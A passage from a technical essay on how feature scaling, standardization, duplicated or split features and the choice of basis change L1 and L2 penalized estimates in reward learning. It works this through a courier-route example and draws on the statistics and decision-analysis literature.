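To make the shrinkage equal for all binary features, the analyst must choose s so that q drops out. This means dividing by the variance under L1 (s = v) and by the standard deviation under L2 (s² = v). The corrections differ because rescaling a feature changes an L1 penalty in proportion to s and a squared penalty in proportion to s². The table applies the formulas to a true weight of 1, with λ set in each row so that an evenly split feature gets a weight of 0.90.

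| Penalty and scaling | q = 50% | q = 10% | q = 5% | q = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1, no scaling | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0 |
| L1, standard deviation | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| L1, variance | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| L2, no scaling | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| L2, standard deviation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| L2, variance | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The elastic net has no such correction, because its L1 part needs s proportional to v, its L2 part needs s² proportional to v, and no scaling can do both for features with different shares of ones. Larsson and Wallin instead leave the features unscaled and multiply each feature's term in both penalties by its v. An IRL method that penalizes both absolute and squared values, as Mehrdad and colleagues do for changes in the weights, would face the same conflict.

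Scaling features to equalize shrinkage makes the weights of unbalanced features noisier. If a feature equals 1 in 1% of 1,000 cases, ten cases largely determine its weight, so penalizing that weight less also preserves more of its noise. Larsson and Wallin prove that as a feature becomes extremely unbalanced, the probability that L1 gives it a non-zero weight tends to 0 without scaling and to 1 with variance scaling, whether or not the feature is relevant. With standardization, the probability tends to a value in between that depends on the penalty and the noise. In a simulation with 500 cases and 1,000 binary features, of which 20 were relevant, the unscaled lasso consistently gave a weight of zero to the relevant feature that equaled 1 in 99% of cases. Stronger scaling recovered such features but made their estimates more variable.

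Reward features are often binary and rare. For example, a careful courier seldom runs a red light, rides on the pavement or hits a pedestrian. These events are rare partly because the courier wants to avoid them. The more strongly the courier objects to running red lights, the fewer of them appear in the GPS traces, and the more an L1 penalty shrinks the weight. An analyst who reads small weights as weak preferences could therefore mistake the courier's strongest preferences for weak ones.

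How serious this is depends on what the record contains. In pairwise comparisons, the relevant variance is the variance of the difference in the feature between the two routes, so a red light on the rejected route counts as much as one on the chosen route. With GPS traces alone, the analyst has to supply the alternative routes, and the variance depends on which ones the analyst picks. If the two routes never differ on a feature, any penalty sets its weight to zero.

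For features that vary, the shrinkage fades slowly as the amount of data grows. Without scaling, a binary feature that equals 1 in 1% of cases needs about 25 times as many cases as a feature that equals 1 in half of them to reach the same accuracy under a given penalty.

When features are a mix of binary and continuous, the analyst also has to decide what change in a continuous feature is comparable to switching a binary one from 0 to 1. Suppose the courier's features are kilometres of quiet road, which the analyst standardizes, and whether the route passes a school. Larsson and Wallin show that if the school feature is evenly split and keeps its 0/1 coding, the L1 penalty treats passing a school as comparable to four standard deviations of quiet road. If the analyst standardizes both features, passing a school is comparable to two standard deviations. They adopt two as their default, based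 on an argument by the statistician Andrew Gelman, but say that the choice should depend on knowledge of the data. In reward learning, how much passing a school matters relative to quiet road is part of what the analyst set out to learn, and by choosing a normalization the analyst has already assumed something about it.

Many plausible reward features are also products of simpler ones, such as the length of cobbled road on a route if it is raining. Larsson and Wallin simulated a binary feature, a continuous feature and their product. They found that standardizing the product, which is common practice, shrank its weight too much and picked the right model only when the binary feature was close to evenly split. Dividing the product by the scales of its two parts worked better. Standardizing could therefore hide the courier's dislike of wet cobbles if it seldom rains.

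### Standardization and the reference distribution

Standardizing a feature removes the dependence on its units. In *On the practice of rescaling covariates*, Sardy considers a change from kilometres to metres. The feature and its standard deviation both become 1,000 times larger, so dividing the feature by its standard deviation gives the same numbers as before. The fit therefore does not depend on the unit, whatever the value of λ.

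Like any other rescaling, standardization changes the penalty. Sardy shows that it amounts to multiplying each original weight by its feature's standard deviation before penalizing it. For the courier, the L1 version is

σ₁|w₁| + σ₂|w₂|,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of quiet kilometres and parks. (Centring makes no difference here, because the means cancel when the analyst subtracts one route from another.) A standard deviation, however, belongs to a feature over some set of cases. The analyst has to choose that set, the reference distribution, and the courier's choices don't determine it.

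A small city with six routes is enough to show the consequences. Each pair of numbers gives a route's quiet kilometres and parks: (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6), (1, 0) and a long canal path, (11, 0). The record contains two kinds of delivery. On one, the courier takes (1, 2) over (0, 0), and on the other (3, 6) over (2, 4), each with log-odds of 5. Every recorded difference is (1, 2), so the constraint is still w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Three reference distributions seem reasonable:

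- the demonstrated routes, (1, 2) and (3, 6), which the courier takes equally often;
- all six possible routes, counted once each;
- the routes of a random traveller, who turns at random at every junction and, in this city, ends up equally often on (1, 0) and (2, 4).

| Reference distribution | σ₁, σ₂ | L2 weights | L2 test score | L1 weights | L1 test score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
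| Demonstrated routes | 1, 2 | (2.5, 1.25) | 1.25 | any split from (5, 0) to (0, 2.5) | anywhere from 5 to −2.5 |
| All possible routes | 3.70, 2.31 | (0.44, 2.28) | −1.83 | (0, 2.5) | −2.5 |
| Random traveller | 0.5, 2 | (4, 0.5) | 3.5 | (5, 0) | 5 |

All three analysts standardized, so each would get the same answer in miles as in kilometres. They still disagree about whether the courier would give up a park for a quiet kilometre. Over all possible routes, the canal path makes quiet road vary a lot, which raises the penalty on its weight. The random traveller never reaches the canal, so quiet road varies little and its weight is penalized less. Standardizing has the same effect as choosing a unit, with σ₂/σ₁ taking the place of k in the earlier formula.

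On the demonstrated routes, the value of the parks feature is always twice that of the quiet-kilometres feature, so the two become identical after standardization. The L1 minimum is then not unique, and the resulting weights depend on the software. This happens whenever two features vary in exact proportion over the reference distribution, which is when the analyst relies on the penalty to determine their weights.

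Using demonstrations as the reference set also fails when a feature never varies in them. If a courier never runs a red light, the number of red lights run has a standard deviation of zero, and the analyst cannot divide by it. This hardly matters in regression, where, as Sardy notes, a constant feature merges into the intercept, but in reward learning a feature may be constant because the person cares about it a great deal. Other normalizations also need a reference set. Max-abs divides by the largest absolute value in the set, and Larsson and Wallin show that for normally distributed features this divisor tends to grow with sample size.

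Sardy objects that standardization can discard a scale that was already meaningful. His example is a method for smoothing a noisy curve, in which each feature represents a possible jump at one point and all the jumps share a unit. Standardizing penalizes a jump near the ends less than an equal jump in the middle. In a simulation, the fitted curve became too wiggly at the ends, and its squared error was 30% higher than with Sardy's alternative. Reward features that count minutes on different kinds of road would be similar. They already share a unit, so dividing each by its standard deviation would penalize the weight on a rare road type less for no good reason.

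The alternative is to scale each feature by the standard error of its least-squares weight. Sardy notes that this is also independent of units, which is true if the data determine the weights. In the courier's district they don't, and for that case Sardy recommends replacing the missing matrix inverse with the Moore–Penrose inverse. Applied to the recorded differences, this gives L2 weights of about (0.29, 2.35) with quiet road in kilometres and (4.99, 0.004) with quiet road in stretches of 100 m. The method therefore stops being independent of units when several sets of weights fit the data equally well and the penalty determines which is selected.

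Scaling by the standard deviation is also open to question in a logit model like the courier's. *Feature Selection in Generalized Linear models via the Lasso* (Mathur, Moka and Botev, 2023) points out that in linear regression a feature's variance equals the curvature of the misfit along its weight, which is how sharply the fit worsens as the weight moves. In a logit model the variance and the curvature differ, because each case contributes to the curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. A comparison in which the courier chooses the same option 99.3% of the time counts about one thirty-eighth as much as an even one. The paper proposes scaling by the curvature and updating it during the fit, and reports that this can significantly improve the lasso's performance. In a reward model, this would make each feature's scale depend on the inferred preferences as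 well as on the routes.

Penalizing the size of the reward function instead of the size of its weights also removes the dependence on units, but someone still has to choose which cases to measure it over.

### When standardizing helps an L1 fit

Statistical textbooks mostly tell readers to standardize before using the lasso. Freijeiro-González, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga (2025) tested that advice in *Guidelines for LASSO and derivatives use under different dependence and scale structures*. They simulated data with 100 features, of which 10 or 15 affected the outcome, and varied whether the features had different variances and whether they were correlated. They ran the lasso on raw and on standardized features, with 500 simulated datasets for each setting.

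Standardizing made almost no difference when all features had the same variance. When the features were independent but had different variances, the lasso without standardization tended to select high-variance features whether or not they were relevant. Standardizing reduced this tendency somewhat, but it also led the lasso to select more irrelevant features overall.

Standardization did worst when features were strongly correlated and only the relevant ones had unusual variances. With 50 cases, standardizing found no more of the relevant features than the raw lasso and added many irrelevant ones. When some irrelevant features also had large variances, the raw lasso often selected those, and it replaced low-variance relevant features with correlated neighbours. Standardizing corrected some of these errors but again added irrelevant features.

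Freijeiro-González and colleagues attribute the harm to a disruption of the dependence between features. This explanation needs qualifying, because rescaling a feature changes which features, and which combinations of them, vary most, but leaves its correlation with every other feature unchanged. The raw lasso was using the information in those variances. The simulations also favored the raw lasso. All relevant features had equal weights, so those with the largest variances explained most of the outcome, and six of the ten relevant features had larger variances than ordinary irrelevant features. The researchers expect the raw lasso to do badly if only irrelevant features have large scales.

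On one of its three real datasets, however, standardization improved feature selection. The dataset contains 14 body measurements of 239 men, on very different scales, and the task is to predict body fat, which the people who compiled the data had calculated from body density. After standardization, several of the methods, including two of the three lasso variants, selected density alone. On the raw data, most of the lasso-type methods also selected features that the calculation had not used. On a wine dataset whose features had similar scales, standardization made little difference.

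Standardizing tends to help when irrelevant features have large numerical spreads, and tends to hurt when relevant features have large spreads and are correlated with other features. A statistician running a simulation knows which case applies, but an analyst inferring the courier's reward doesn't, because the analyst is still trying to find out which features are relevant. The quiet-road feature may vary more than the parks feature simply because the city has a canal, and that difference alone isn't evidence about which one the courier cares about.

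## Duplicating a feature or splitting it into parts

Standardization fixes the scale of each feature, but the analyst also decides how many features describe the same thing. Copying a feature means recording one quantity more than once, for example by including quiet kilometres from both the city's noise map and a cycling app. Splitting a feature means replacing it with parts that add up to it, such as large parks and small parks in place of all parks. Copying a feature reduces the L2 penalty for rewarding it, while splitting it increases both the L1 and L2 penalties.

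Both changes add entries to the feature list, so neither is strictly a reparametrization. Copying a feature doesn't change which rewards can be expressed, but it gives each reward many possible weight vectors. Splitting a feature usually enlarges the set of expressible rewards, since large and small parks, for example, can now have different weights.

### Copies under an L2 penalty

Suppose k columns of the courier's data all contain quiet kilometres. The reward depends only on the total weight on those columns, W, but the penalty depends on how W is divided. Equal shares of W/k give the smallest sum of squares,

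k × (W/k)² = W²/k,

because moving an amount t from one equal share to another adds 2t² to the sum and changes nothing else. The L2 fit therefore always divides the weight equally, and the effective penalty on the reward is W²/k + w₂². A single column containing √k times the quiet kilometres would have a weight of W/√k and the same penalty. Four copies are thus equivalent to measuring quiet road in units of 500 m, and a hundred copies to using the 100 m unit.

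The courier's record requires W + 2w₂ = 5. The penalty on that line is smallest when W = 5k/(k + 4) and w₂ = 10/(k + 4).

| Columns of quiet km | L2 weights (total per km, per park) | Test score | Chance of taking the quieter route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 2) | −1 | 27% |
| 2 | (1.67, 1.67) | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | (2.5, 1.25) | 1.25 | 78% |
| 16 | (4, 0.5) | 3.5 | 97% |

All four fits explain the record perfectly. Adding one redundant column makes the model rate the test options equally, and adding more reverses its prediction.

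Redundant columns can be in different units. If they contain a₁, a₂ and so on times the same quantity, the penalty is W²/(a₁² + a₂² + …). For example, a courier who rides at a steady 15 km/h spends four minutes on each quiet kilometre, so a column for minutes on quiet roads adds 4² = 16 to the denominator. This column shifts the answer to about (4.05, 0.48), as sixteen extra copies of the kilometre column would.

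Copying a feature also weakens the shrinkage of weights that the data do identify. In the earlier comparison of two analysts, the score on the single recorded pair was 1.67. With four quiet columns and the same λ, it is 2.22.

### Copies under an L1 penalty

Splitting a weight between copies of a feature does not reduce the L1 penalty, because the absolute values of shares with the same sign add up to the absolute value of the total. Adding exact copies therefore leaves the total weight and every prediction unchanged. The courier's L1 solution was (0, 2.5), and the total weights keep those values however many copies of the quiet-kilometres column the analyst adds.

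L1 doesn't determine how the weight is divided among the copies. Suppose the analyst takes one count of parks from the city's register and another from a tourist map, and the two counts are always equal. Weights of 2.5 and 0, 0 and 2.5, or 1 and 1.5 are all L1 solutions, and the algorithm determines which one the analyst sees. Coordinate descent, a common method that adjusts one weight at a time, starts from zero and gives the full weight to whichever copy it reaches first. The other copy's weight then stays at zero, because moving it would reduce the misfit by exactly as much as it would add to the penalty. An analyst who reads the non-zero weights as a list of what the courier cares about would conclude that the courier cares about the register's parks and not the tourist map's, and would conclude the opposite if the two columns were swapped.

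The guarantee covers only copies in the same unit. Adding the column of quiet minutes changes the L1 reward, because each recorded pair differs by four quiet minutes and only two parks. All the weight moves to quiet minutes, at 1.25 per minute or 5 per kilometre, as it did when the analyst measured quiet road in a small unit.

Near-duplicate features cause similar trouble. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, note that the lasso tends to pick one feature from a highly correlated group and "does not care which one is selected". For two features, they relate the gap between the weights to the angle between the outcome and the difference between the features. That angle need not approach a right angle as the correlation approaches 1, so the weights need not converge. If the noise map and the cycling app differ only through recording errors, those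 errors can determine which source gets the weight.

### Adding a squared term to break the tie

Zou and Hastie proposed the elastic net, which penalizes both the absolute values and the squares of the weights, partly to deal with groups of correlated features. Their main example was genetics, where a dataset may contain thousands of genes and fewer than 100 samples. Genes in the same biological pathway are often highly correlated, and a researcher would want the model to select the whole group rather than one arbitrary member.

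*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Elastic Net, with Applications to Microarrays* (Zou and Hastie, 2003) proves that any strictly convex penalty gives identical features equal weights, whatever its strength. A penalty is strictly convex if its value at the midpoint between any two different weight vectors is lower than the average of its values at the two. If two copies of a feature had unequal weights, swapping those weights would give another solution with the same fit and the same penalty. The midpoint of the two solutions would fit equally well, since the total weight is unchanged, but its penalty would be lower, so the original weights could not have been optimal. The argument assumes that the penalty treats both copies alike, as the elastic net does. It places no condition on the measure of misfit, as the paper points out, so it covers the logit model of the courier's choices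 as well as linear regression. It does not cover the L1 penalty, because that penalty is constant along the line between two divisions of the same total.

For standardized features with correlation ρ and weights of the same sign, Zou and Hastie also bound the gap between the weights. As a fraction of the sum of the absolute outcomes, it is at most

√(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂,

where λ₂ is the coefficient on the squared weights. With λ₂ = 1, the bound is 0.14 at a correlation of 0.99 and 0.014 at 0.9999. As λ₂ shrinks, the bound rises and soon guarantees very little. Exact copies get equal weights under any positive λ₂, but near-copies may not.

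The squared term makes the division among copies predictable, but it also makes the total weight depend on the number of copies again. When k copies of quiet kilometres share a total weight W equally, the absolute part of the penalty is still |W|, while the squared part falls to W²/k. If the analyst gives both parts the same very small coefficient, the courier's weights are (0.8, 2.1) with one quiet column, (2, 1.5) with four and (3.2, 0.9) with sixteen. The test score rises from −1.3 to 0.5 to 2.3. An analyst whose feature list contains duplicates therefore has to choose between an arbitrary division of the weight under L1 and a reward that depends on the duplicates under the elastic net.

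### Splitting a feature into parts

Now suppose the analyst replaces parks with two features, large parks and small parks, and every recorded pair of routes differs by one of each. The record fixes

w₁ + w_large + w_small = 5.

The L2 solution now gives each of the three features the same weight, 5/3. The reward per quiet kilometre rises from 1 to 5/3, and the reward per park falls from 2 to 5/3. In the test choice, the courier gives up a park of either kind for a quiet kilometre, and this trade now scores 0 instead of −1.

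L1 no longer favours parks. A unit of weight on large parks adds as much to the score as a unit on quiet road, so any nonnegative weights that add up to 5 minimize the L1 penalty. These solutions describe, among others, a courier who cares only about quiet, one who cares about all parks equally and one who cares only about large parks. If the park in the test choice is large, the score can be anything from −5 to 5.

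Splitting a feature raises the penalty because each part needs the full weight. To give a reward of w per park, large parks and small parks must each have weight w, so the L1 penalty doubles to 2|w| and the L2 penalty doubles to 2w². If parks are split into k parts that always occur in equal amounts, the L2 penalty on the courier's reward is w₁² + kw₂², which is k times the penalty for k copies of quiet kilometres. The same w₁ and w₂ minimize both penalties, so splitting parks into k equal parts has the same effect on the L2 reward as using k copies of quiet kilometres.

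Splitting a feature into unequal parts also gives the parts unequal weights. If the analyst returns to a single count of parks and splits quiet road into residential streets and cycle paths, with 0.8 km of street and 0.2 km of path in every recorded difference, the L2 weights are about 0.85 per kilometre of street, 0.21 per kilometre of path and 2.14 per park. The courier appears to value streets four times as much as cycle paths, but nothing in the record supports this, since the two never vary separately. L2 gives streets the larger weight only because the recorded routes differ more in streets. The same problem can arise when an algorithm learns the features, since a learned dictionary may split one feature into several as it grows.

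Analysts often add a breakdown while keeping the total. When the features are quiet kilometres, all parks, large parks and small parks, the L2 reward is about 0.71 per quiet kilometre and 2.14 per park. Each park earns reward through both its size class and the total, so the same reward per park incurs a smaller L2 penalty. Adding detail about parks can therefore raise or lower their inferred value, depending on whether the total stays in the list.

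Splitting a yes-or-no category can increase shrinkage even when the data identify the weights. The parts are rarer than the whole, so Larsson and Wallin's result for rare features applies to them.

### Dividing a state in a table of rewards

In methods such as Ng and Russell's linear programme, where every state has its own reward, the number of states is also a choice of features. Suppose the courier detours through the market square and over a bridge on every trip, and a combined reward of 5 for the two places explains the detour. The L1 penalty is the same however the 5 is divided, as long as neither reward is negative, while the L2 penalty is smallest when each place gets 2.5.

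The analyst then splits the square into two states, one for day and one for night, because traffic differs between them. The courier makes the detour at both times. Rewarding the square now means rewarding two states, which doubles the penalty on that reward, so L1 puts all 5 on the bridge. L2 gives 1.67 to the square at each time and 3.33 to the bridge. The courier's behaviour hasn't changed, but the inferred reward has moved towards the bridge, which the analyst described in less detail.

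Dividing the square into a western and an eastern half has the opposite effect if every trip crosses both. The courier then collects both rewards on each trip, so the halves act as copies. Ignoring discounting, L2 gives each half 1.67, for a total of 3.33, and leaves 1.67 for the bridge. The L1 penalty is still the same however the reward is divided between the square and the bridge. A finer map can therefore raise or lower the penalty for rewarding a place, depending on whether a trip visits one of the new states or all of them.

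### When people state the weights themselves

An analyst might try to avoid these problems by asking the courier how much each feature matters. Decision analysts have long asked people for weights, usually to help them choose between options such as power plants or traffic plans. In the standard additive model, each attribute of an option gets a score from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and the option's value is the weighted sum of these scores, with weights that add up to 1. If the analyst divides an attribute into sub-attributes, the weights of the sub-attributes should add up to the weight of the original.

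In many experiments, the weights people give to the parts of a split attribute add up to more than the weight they give to the whole. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, described three objectives to people using three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The effect appeared with several ways of asking for weights, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out an attribute makes it more salient and easier to bring to mind.

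In one experiment in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998), the average weights were 0.47 for attribute A and 0.53 for attribute B. When A had two parts and B had four, the parts of A received 0.36 in total and the parts of B received 0.64. These averages are close to the 0.33 and 0.67 that people would produce by ignoring the content of the attributes and weighting all six parts equally.

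However, averages can mislead here. One of Pöyhönen's subjects gave A and B weights of 0.23 and 0.77 before the division and 0.21 and 0.79 after it. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) shows that averages over large groups tend towards equal weights and do not describe how individuals behave. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen, 2001) reports a later experiment that did find changes within individuals, but dividing an attribute lowered its weight in some cases and raised it in others.

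Pöyhönen attributes many of these changes to people giving numbers that reflect only the ranking of the attributes, which the analyst then rescales to add up to one. With the SMARTER method, which uses only ranks, splitting an attribute can therefore raise or lower its total weight. The method gives two attributes weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and three attributes about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. Suppose someone consistently ranks attributes by their true weights, which are 0.6 for parks and 0.4 for quiet. Parks rank first and get 0.75. If parks are split into two kinds worth about 0.3 each, the two kinds rank second and third and get 0.39 together. If the true weight of parks is 0.3 instead, the same split raises their weight from 0.25 to 0.39.

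The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) studied a real decision about regulating a lake and river system and tested whether instruction and training could remove the bias. Most of the students avoided the bias, but for nearly all the local residents, who had a stake in the water levels, an attribute's total weight grew in proportion to its number of sub-attributes.

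One explanation is that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, modelled this idea, and weights from employees of an electric utility were consistent with the model. In a simple version, the stated weight is a mixture of the equal weight and the true one. Pöyhönen's averages would then imply that the equal weight made up about two thirds of the mixture, or about one eighth for the steady subject. The evidence from practice is less clear. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, analysed 61 environmental and energy cases and found signs that uneven numbers of sub-objectives distort weights, but no evidence of a general tendency to weight all objectives equally.

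When the researchers split attributes in the experiments, the total weight usually went up, unlike in the L2 results, because the scales were different. Each sub-attribute gets its own score from 0 to 1, so if large and small parks always rise and fall together, each has the same score that parks had as a whole, and the parts become copies. Standardizing after a split has the same effect in a penalized fit. When the analyst standardizes over the demonstrated routes, splitting a single parks feature into large and small parks raises the L2 reward per park from 1.25 to 1.67. Without standardization, the same split lowers it from 2 to 1.67.

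In that standardized list, all the features differ by the same amount in every recorded pair, so L2 gives them equal weights, as would a person who started from equal weights and never adjusted them. But copying a feature under L2 can only raise its total weight, while splitting an attribute sometimes lowers the weight people give it. The L2 effect also disappears if the analyst records enough choices that trade quiet kilometres against parks, whereas a person who anchors on equal weights may do so again with every new list. Marttunen and colleagues describe projects in which analysts tried to prevent this anchoring by asking for the weights of the main objectives before showing anyone the sub-objectives.

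## Replacing features by their combinations

After rescaling, copying or splitting, each feature still describes a single quantity. Analysts also combine several quantities into one feature, such as an index of how pleasant a route is. Principal component analysis, a standard method, does this automatically by replacing correlated features with uncorrelated combinations of them.

Suppose the courier's analyst replaces quiet kilometres and parks with their sum and their difference:

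s = φ₁ + φ₂ and d = φ₁ − φ₂.

The sum is a rough amenity score, and the difference shows whether a route's amenities are mostly quiet road or mostly parks. The analyst can recover the old features by adding or subtracting the new ones and halving the result, so the change is a reparametrization. A reward with weights w_s and w_d on the new features gives w_s + w_d per quiet kilometre and w_s − w_d per park. In the district where every recorded pair differs by one quiet kilometre and two parks, the pairs now differ by (3, −1), and the record fixes

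3w_s − w_d = 5.

The L2 solution is (1.5, −0.5), which points along (3, −1). It gives 1 per quiet kilometre and 2 per park, as before. The matrix for this change satisfies AᵀA = 2I, so it combines a reflection with a stretch, which is one of the harmless changes for L2.

The L1 solution does change. A unit of weight on the sum adds 3 to the score, while a unit on the difference changes it by only 1, so L1 puts all the weight on the sum.

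| Features | Penalty | Weights on those features | Per quiet km, per park | Test score | Chance of taking the quieter route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet km, parks | L2 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | −1 | 27% |
| Quiet km, parks | L1 | (0, 2.5) | (0, 2.5) | −2.5 | 8% |
| Sum, difference | L2 | (1.5, −0.5) | (1, 2) | −1 | 27% |
| Sum, difference | L1 | (1.67, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 0 | 50% |

In the test choice, one route has one more park and one fewer quiet kilometre than the other. The sum is therefore the same for both routes, and so is the new L1 reward.

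In terms of the original weights, the new L1 penalty is |w₁ + w₂|/2 + |w₁ − w₂|/2, which equals the larger of |w₁| and |w₂|. The smaller weight can therefore grow in magnitude without increasing the penalty until the two magnitudes are equal. The L1 penalty, which set one weight to zero with the original features, makes w₁ and w₂ equal when the analyst replaces those features with their sum and difference.

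### Sparsity depends on the basis

Both L1 analysts find one non-zero weight out of two. The first would report that the courier cares only about parks, and the second that the courier cares only about total amenity. Each reward needs two non-zero weights when written in the other analyst's features. A reward of 2.5 per park has the weights (1.25, −1.25) on the sum and the difference, and the total-amenity reward has the weights (5/3, 5/3) on quiet kilometres and parks. The analysts cannot tell which reward is simpler by counting non-zero weights until they agree on a list of features.

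Any non-zero reward has a single non-zero weight in a basis that includes it as a feature. For the reward (3, 1), the features could be 3φ₁ + φ₂ and parks, which gives the weights (1, 0). The recorded pairs then differ by (5, 2), so the L1 penalty also selects this reward. With two or more features, some other basis makes every weight of the same reward non-zero, so the number of non-zero weights depends on the basis for every reward except the zero reward. Philosophers have made a similar point about theories, whose simplicity depends on the language used to state them.

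### Any consistent reward can be the smallest

The earlier result for one type of comparison, that every consistent reward is the L2 minimum-norm solution in some basis, holds for any number of them. Suppose the data fix the equations

Cw = b,

where each row of C is a recorded feature difference and b lists the corresponding scores, at least one of them non-zero. Let w₀ be any solution. Then there is a feature basis in which the reward w₀·φ is the unique L2 minimum-norm solution.

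The L2 penalty for the features Aφ is wᵀMw in terms of the original weights w, where M = (AᵀA)⁻¹. M is symmetric and positive definite, meaning wᵀMw is positive for every non-zero w. Conversely, we can get any symmetric positive definite M by taking A to be the inverse of M's square root. So it is enough to find a suitable M, which takes three steps.

1. Choose a vector u that is a weighted sum of the rows of C (in other words, lies in the row space of C) and has u·w₀ > 0. One such vector is u = Cᵀb, since u·w₀ = b·Cw₀ = b·b, the sum of the squared scores.
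2. Choose a positive definite M with Mw₀ = u. The matrix M = uuᵀ/(u·w₀) + I − w₀w₀ᵀ/‖w₀‖² works. The first term maps w₀ to u, and the remaining terms map it to zero. For any vector x, the first term contributes (u·x)²/(u·w₀) to xᵀMx, and the rest contributes the squared length of the part of x at right angles to w₀. Both contributions vanish only if x is zero.
3. Compare w₀ with any other solution, w₀ + z. Since both satisfy the equations, Cz = 0, so z is at right angles to every row of C and therefore to u. The penalty on w₀ + z is w₀ᵀMw₀ + 2z·u + zᵀMz. The middle term is zero and the last is positive, so w₀ has the smaller penalty.

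For the courier, C has the single row (1, 2) and b is 5, so u can be (1, 2). To make (3, 1) the smallest solution, the analyst can use the matrix M = diag(1/3, 2), which maps (3, 1) to (1, 2). Because M is diagonal, it rescales the features without mixing them. It corresponds to the 408-metre unit in the earlier comparison of two analysts.

The weights (7, −1) also fit the record, since 7 − 2 = 5, but no choice of units can make them the smallest. A diagonal M with positive entries preserves signs, so it would map (7, −1) to a vector with a positive first entry and a negative second one, which can't be a multiple of (1, 2). The matrix

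M = [[2/7, 1], [1, 5]]

does map (7, −1) to (1, 2), and it is positive definite because its diagonal entries and its determinant, 3/7, are positive. Its off-diagonal entries mean that the new features must mix the old ones.

The mixture can look reasonable. Suppose the analyst thinks park entrances are noisy and deducts 200 metres of quiet road for every park on a route. The features are now net quiet road and parks, and the recorded pairs differ by 0.6 km and two parks. If the analyst records net quiet road in units of about 131 metres, the pairs differ by (4.58, 2), and the L2 solution is about (0.92, 0.40), or 7 per net quiet kilometre and 0.4 per park. Each extra park also reduces net quiet road by 0.2 km, which lowers the reward by 1.4, so its overall effect is −1. In the original features, the reward is therefore (7, −1), under which the courier would accept the test choice 99.97% of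 the time.

The weight on parks is positive in the new basis and negative in the original one, even though the reward function is the same. In the original basis, the weight is the value of an extra park with no change in quiet road, while in the new basis it is the value of an extra park with no change in net quiet road, which requires 200 more metres of quiet road to offset the deduction. Anyone who reads the sign of a weight as a like or a dislike therefore has to know which other features are held fixed.

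Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues (2020), in *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization*, prove a version of this theorem for linear regression, using almost the same matrix. They wanted to know which norm an optimizer's solution minimizes, where an optimizer is an algorithm that searches for good weights. They show that every perfect fit minimizes some quadratic norm. They also show that if gradient descent starts from zero and multiplies each step by a fixed matrix P, it reaches the solution with the smallest wᵀP⁻¹w. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020) derives the same result. Here P corresponds to AᵀA, so multiplying the steps by P has the same effect on the solution as changing the features.

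The condition b ≠ 0 is necessary. If the courier took each route in every recorded pair half the time, b would be zero, and the zero reward would fit perfectly and have the smallest norm in every basis. If C has full column rank, the theorem still holds, but the choice of basis doesn't affect which reward is selected because the equations have only one solution. An L1 version also holds if the analyst includes w₀·φ as a feature and scales down the other features enough.

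In each case, the analyst has to build the basis with w₀ in mind. An analyst who fixes the feature list before looking at the record cannot do this, and the penalty then rules out most of the rewards consistent with the record. But if another analyst chose a different list, also before looking at the record, the penalty would rule out different rewards.

### When the data give only inequalities

If the courier never errs, the analyst looks for the smallest weights that give every recorded pair a score of at least 1. In any basis, a weight vector whose scores all exceed 1 cannot be the smallest, because shrinking it slightly would lower the penalty and still keep every score above 1. The penalty therefore fixes the length of the vector, but the direction it selects depends on the basis.

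Take any weights that give every recorded pair a positive score, and scale them until the lowest score is exactly 1. Let u be the feature difference of the pair with that score, and build M as before. The scaled vector then has the smallest penalty among all vectors that score exactly 1 on that pair. Any vector that scores more than 1 on it has a larger penalty, because shrinking that vector until it scores 1 lowers its penalty, but not below the scaled vector's. The scaled vector therefore has a smaller penalty than any other vector that meets all the requirements.

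Suppose the courier always takes the first route in two kinds of pair, which differ by (1, 2) and (1, 0). In the original features, the smallest weights under L2 are (1, 0), so an analyst would infer that the courier is indifferent to parks. The vector (7, −1) scores 5 and 7 on the two pairs, and dividing it by 5 to bring the lower score to 1 gives (1.4, −0.2). This is the smallest reward when the features are parks and net quiet road in units of 131 metres, so an analyst using those features would infer that the courier avoids parks.

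Vaswani and colleagues prove the corresponding result for linear classifiers, where any direction that separates the data is the maximum-margin direction in some quadratic norm. They call the usual practice of measuring convergence towards the L2 margin "arbitrary" and show that a norm based on the covariance of the data can give better generalization. For regression without noise, however, they show that no norm improves uniformly on L2, even when the covariance of the features is known exactly.

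### Why dependence on the basis can help

Ng showed that methods that never depend on the basis have a drawback. He calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if rotating all the training cases and the test case in the same way leaves the prediction unchanged. His examples include logistic regression with an L2 penalty or no penalty, most support-vector machines, and neural networks whose initial weights have no preferred direction. They do not include L1-penalized logistic regression or decision trees that split on one feature at a time.

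Methods that first replace the features with their principal components are also rotationally invariant, provided the analyst does not rescale the original features beforehand. An L1 fit on the components therefore gives the same predictions after any rotation of the original features. But the fit is sparse in the components and cannot exploit sparsity in the original features.

#### How many examples each method needs

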